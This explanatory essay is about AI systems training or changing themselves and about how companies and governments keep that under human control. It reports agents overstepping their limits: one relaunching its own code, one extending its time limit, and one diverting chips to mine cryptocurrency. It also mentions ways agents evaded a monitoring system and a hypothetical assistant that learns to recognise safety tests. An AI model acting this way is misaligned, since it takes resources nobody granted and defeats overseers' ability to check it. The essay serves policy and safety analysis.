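Companies that sell fine-tuning treat it as routine. Baseten considers continual learning essentially solved for narrow tasks, such as summarising documents or extracting data, because a customer can retrain whenever the data shifts. In its view, ten fine-tuning runs on 100,000 examples each differ little from one run on a million. It thinks a model that works like an employee is much harder to train, since nobody can list all of an employee's tasks in advance, and an employee may hear an instruction only once. Baseten concludes that the cost of continual learning rises with the generality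 of the model. Baseten builds infrastructure for specialised models, so it would profit if customers agreed, but the experiments on forgetting also support its conclusion.

Training costs make it hard to build a new general model from scratch, but they are hardly an obstacle to changing an existing one, which is what a model would do if it updated its own weights.

### Budget and permission

The cost of a training run, meaning how much of a limited resource it uses, is separate from the authority to start it. That authority depends on passwords, quotas and job descriptions. An engineer without the right login can't start even a $2 job, but a scheduling program may be allowed to start million-dollar jobs unattended.

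To change the model the public uses, an agent would need an account that can submit jobs, a quota of chips, a copy of the weights, and write access to the location from which the servers load their checkpoint. A company can grant the first three for research and withhold the fourth, so that the agent can train models within its quota but can't release any of them.

If a company gave a research agent 64 chips to use as it sees fit, the agent would have 10,752 chip-hours a week, worth about $21,500. It would need almost 15 years to complete the large run in the example, but it could do the one-hour fine-tuning job more than 10,000 times a week, and nobody would approve those jobs one by one.

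Grants of this kind already exist on a small scale. The nine agents in Anthropic's study of weak supervisors spent about $18,000 between them, and Kirgis's agents had $3,000 each plus GPU credit. People set the sum and the agents decided how to spend it. In the debugging case from Anthropic's records, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster. Claude reproduced the crash reliably, which presumably meant starting jobs. Anthropic observes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still takes compute. Human effort used to limit how many runs a team could attempt, and without that limit the quota matters more.

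All these loops are human-initiated under the definition used here, because a person granted the budget. The label is less reassuring if the budget renews automatically, because a year could pass without anyone looking at that decision.

The law determines who has authority at the top of a company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public, describes a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove directors who will form a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. People hold all of these powers, and a model would not gain them by becoming more capable. However, directors leave it to people they appoint to write the rules for submitting jobs to a cluster, and a badly written rule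 can give an agent more authority than the directors intended.

### Compute taken without permission

Agents have sometimes used computers in ways nobody asked for. In 2024 the company Sakana AI described its AI Scientist, an agent that writes machine learning papers. In one run the agent edited its code so that the program kept relaunching itself. In another, its experiments ran past their time limit, and it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

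A team at Alibaba reported a more serious case around the start of 2026. During reinforcement learning, its agent ROME opened a connection from the training servers to an outside computer and diverted some of the chips to mining cryptocurrency. A firewall triggered an alert. The team said the agent had not been prompted to do either.

Neither agent trained a successor or changed its own weights on its own initiative. The cases are still relevant because the price of chips did not limit the agents, which were already running on hardware that somebody else had paid for. Only permissions and monitoring restricted them.

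METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looks at the wider danger of "rogue deployment", in which agents run without a company's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. In October, METR published a separate test of OpenAI's system for monitoring such agents. Two researchers found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. When their test began, OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

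Larger runs are harder to hide. If an agent took 10,000 chips for five weeks, other teams would complain on the first day. A one-hour job on one chip would use only 1/240,000 of that cluster's daily capacity. Training costs therefore make unapproved runs easier to detect as well as prevent, but again only when the runs are large.

### Whether scarce chips would slow an automated loop

Even if agents could do everything human researchers do and nobody restricted them, they would still need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend entirely on the supply of compute and on how quickly the agents found ways to use it more efficiently. It names chip production, power grids and the links between chips as possible limits, but thinks a stall is unlikely.

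The debate about how tight these limits would be mostly uses a formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

progress = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, K is the compute available for experiments, and a is the weight given to labour. The key parameter, ρ, determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists often express it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is zero, the formula becomes Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ, the simpler version that Cotra and Tadepalli use.

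With a = ½ and a fixed supply of chips, extra labour speeds up progress by these factors:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The lower three rows are close together at ten times the labour and diverge at a thousand times, where nobody has any data. Measurements at Anthropic today can therefore provide evidence against the top row, which never exceeds 2, but they can't distinguish a ceiling of 32 from no ceiling. Even the case against the top row holds only if the extra progress came from labour and not from extra chips, which Tadepalli disputes.

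Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. They do so easily in the paper's basic model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter. The estimate is weak evidence either way, because it covers only four companies and depends on the choice of model.

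The case for a tight limit is that some questions can be answered only with large experiments. Results on small models don't always carry over to large ones, as with the K2 Team's data mixtures and Anthropic's study of weak supervisors. If small experiments mislead, even a thousand brilliant agents have to wait to run large ones. The agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

Davidson argued in a 2025 essay that the limit is probably looser than ordinary economic estimates suggest. Better researchers choose better experiments, so they learn more from each one, and more efficient training methods let the same chips run more experiments. A ρ of −1 would also mean that an unlimited number of researchers, however good, could only double the pace, which Davidson finds hard to believe. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in labour to giving each researcher ten days for every day that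 passes outside, rather than to employing ten times the staff, who would get in each other's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring.

The formula treats labour as given, but in an automated loop better software also supplies more labour. Let S be the efficiency of the software. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents, so L doubles too. Ideas also get harder to find, and b can stand for how quickly, so that each doubling of S divides what a given effort achieves by 2ᵇ. With ρ = 0 and a fixed K, every doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate of the software by

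2^(a − b)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, growth gets 15% faster at each doubling, even without new chips. With b = 0.7, it gets 13% slower. If ρ is below zero, labour matters less and less as it becomes plentiful, so the loop eventually slows even with b = 0.3, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

Cotra's "naive" extrapolation from the present acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year. This holds only if the loop keeps meeting these conditions for acceleration throughout the year. METR saw no strong diminishing returns so far, as Mowshowitz notes, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

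A shortage of chips would slow such a loop, and whoever controls the chips could stop it. But the shortage wouldn't put a person back in charge of choosing the runs, because an agent with a fixed supply of chips and full permission to use them could still choose runs without supervision.

### Company thresholds

The largest developers have written rules for when AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

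*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two used to. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

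The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1 because readers had found an earlier version, which described compressing two years of AI progress into one, ambiguous. By Cotra's calculation, doubling overall progress takes at least four times as much research labour, so productivity would double long before progress did.

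Anthropic's public position moved quickly in the autumn:

- **Late September.** According to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.
- **2 November.** Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November.** It wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.
- **10 November.** It told investors that it had now met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

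Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. The policy allows for this, since the threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards "not yet". Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on 6 November, judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Since then, the disagreement has been mostly about when Anthropic did so.

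A threshold based on expectation lets Anthropic take precautions before it has clear results. Benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so if Anthropic waited for them, its precautions would always be late. It admitted in its November filings that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom, so the public learned of it from a document for investors.

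Meeting the threshold doesn't stop any training. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a roadmap it wrote for itself. Under the most relevant of these, called "eyes on everything", Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic has reason to do this, since it warned investors that parts of its work may "become difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control".

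Such records would show who or what started each run, which outsiders can now only presume. They wouldn't require a person to approve the run. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but it writes that it can't commit to following them on its own.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. The table gives them as they stood in the companies' 2025 frameworks:

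| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Progress doubles, in substantial part because of AI | A model could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost |
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | An agent better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
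| Google DeepMind | AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

Anthropic treats its two conditions as alternatives, while the other companies treat them as separate levels. OpenAI's lower threshold is easier to reach than a doubling of overall progress because it concerns help to individual researchers. Its upper threshold has the firmest consequence, since OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

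In all three cases the company decides whether it has met its own threshold, though outside review can have some effect. After reviewing the corresponding section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version and published an updated review to match.

### Laws and the British proposal

Some laws set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example run, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, is just over this threshold. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, but wouldn't need the Commission's permission to start the run.

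This kind of rule has the same gap as the argument from cost. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the example model, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The $8 fine-tuning job uses less than a six-hundred-thousandth of that, so it falls below the threshold however much it changes the model's behaviour.

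On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree on the broader principle that humans must always keep control of AI. In the statement, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

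Countries would still have to agree on what counts as control. A company could claim to meet the principle whether a person approves every checkpoint or signs off a yearly budget and lets agents choose thousands of runs within it. Countries would also need a way to check each other's claims. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it thinks training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It adds that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

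### Approving a checkpoint that keeps changing

Companies and governments mostly approve checkpoints. They test one set of weights and decide whether to release it. The result stays informative for as long as those weights stay in service. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains what happens otherwise, using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot that learns from every suggestion its users accept or reject. Six months after release, it may have changed in ways that nobody chose:

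- **New abilities.** Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- **Weaker refusals.** Users who object to a refusal usually have an honest purpose, so CodeBot learns to give in when someone objects.
- **Recognising tests.** CodeBot picks up the formal phrasing of safety tests and behaves more cautiously when it meets it.

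None of this requires an attacker, and a series of small checks can miss it. Suppose CodeBot refuses 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. Two such tests on fresh requests typically differ by about 0.4 points by chance, so a check that compares each checkpoint with the previous one will usually miss the drop. With an update every five hours, as often as Cursor can ship a new Composer, the rate falls to about 85% in a month. A check that compares each new checkpoint with the original would probably detect the decline within about four days, when the rate has fallen by 2 points.

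The Oxford initiative suggests a rule it calls a drift bound. A deployed model must stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and a larger change triggers new tests. Choosing how to measure that distance is hard. The difference between the weights is easy to compute but a poor guide, since GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's mathematics score sixfold by changing 0.016% of its weights. Comparing the two versions' answers is better, but only for the questions compared.

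Full evaluations are also slow. If one takes two weeks, a model updated every five hours will have gone through 67 versions by the end. Under constant testing, a model that learns from its conversations may also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without getting safer.

The initiative's other proposals include detailed logs of what a model has learned, and an architecture that separates the parts that learn from the parts that hold safe behaviour. It also hopes that researchers will learn to inspect the mechanism behind refusals directly, instead of waiting for it to fail. Current methods for this assume that the model does not change. According to the essay, which dates from January 2026, frontier models had not achieved continual learning at scale.

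Even without continuous learning, the number of models is a problem for human review. Baseten expects thousands and eventually millions of specialised models, each improving in its own field. If a company retrained a thousand of them every day and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 167 hours of work a day.

At that volume a person can't approve each checkpoint, but could approve the procedure that produces them: where the data comes from, what the scorer rewards, how far an update may go, and which test results require a return to an earlier version. Cursor's staff already do part of this for Composer. The US Food and Drug Administration does it formally for medical devices, where it can authorise a plan for future software changes together with the device. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application, provided it tests them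 as the plan describes. This works if the manufacturer can list the changes in advance, which is easier for a program that reads X-rays than for a model that learns from what its users type.
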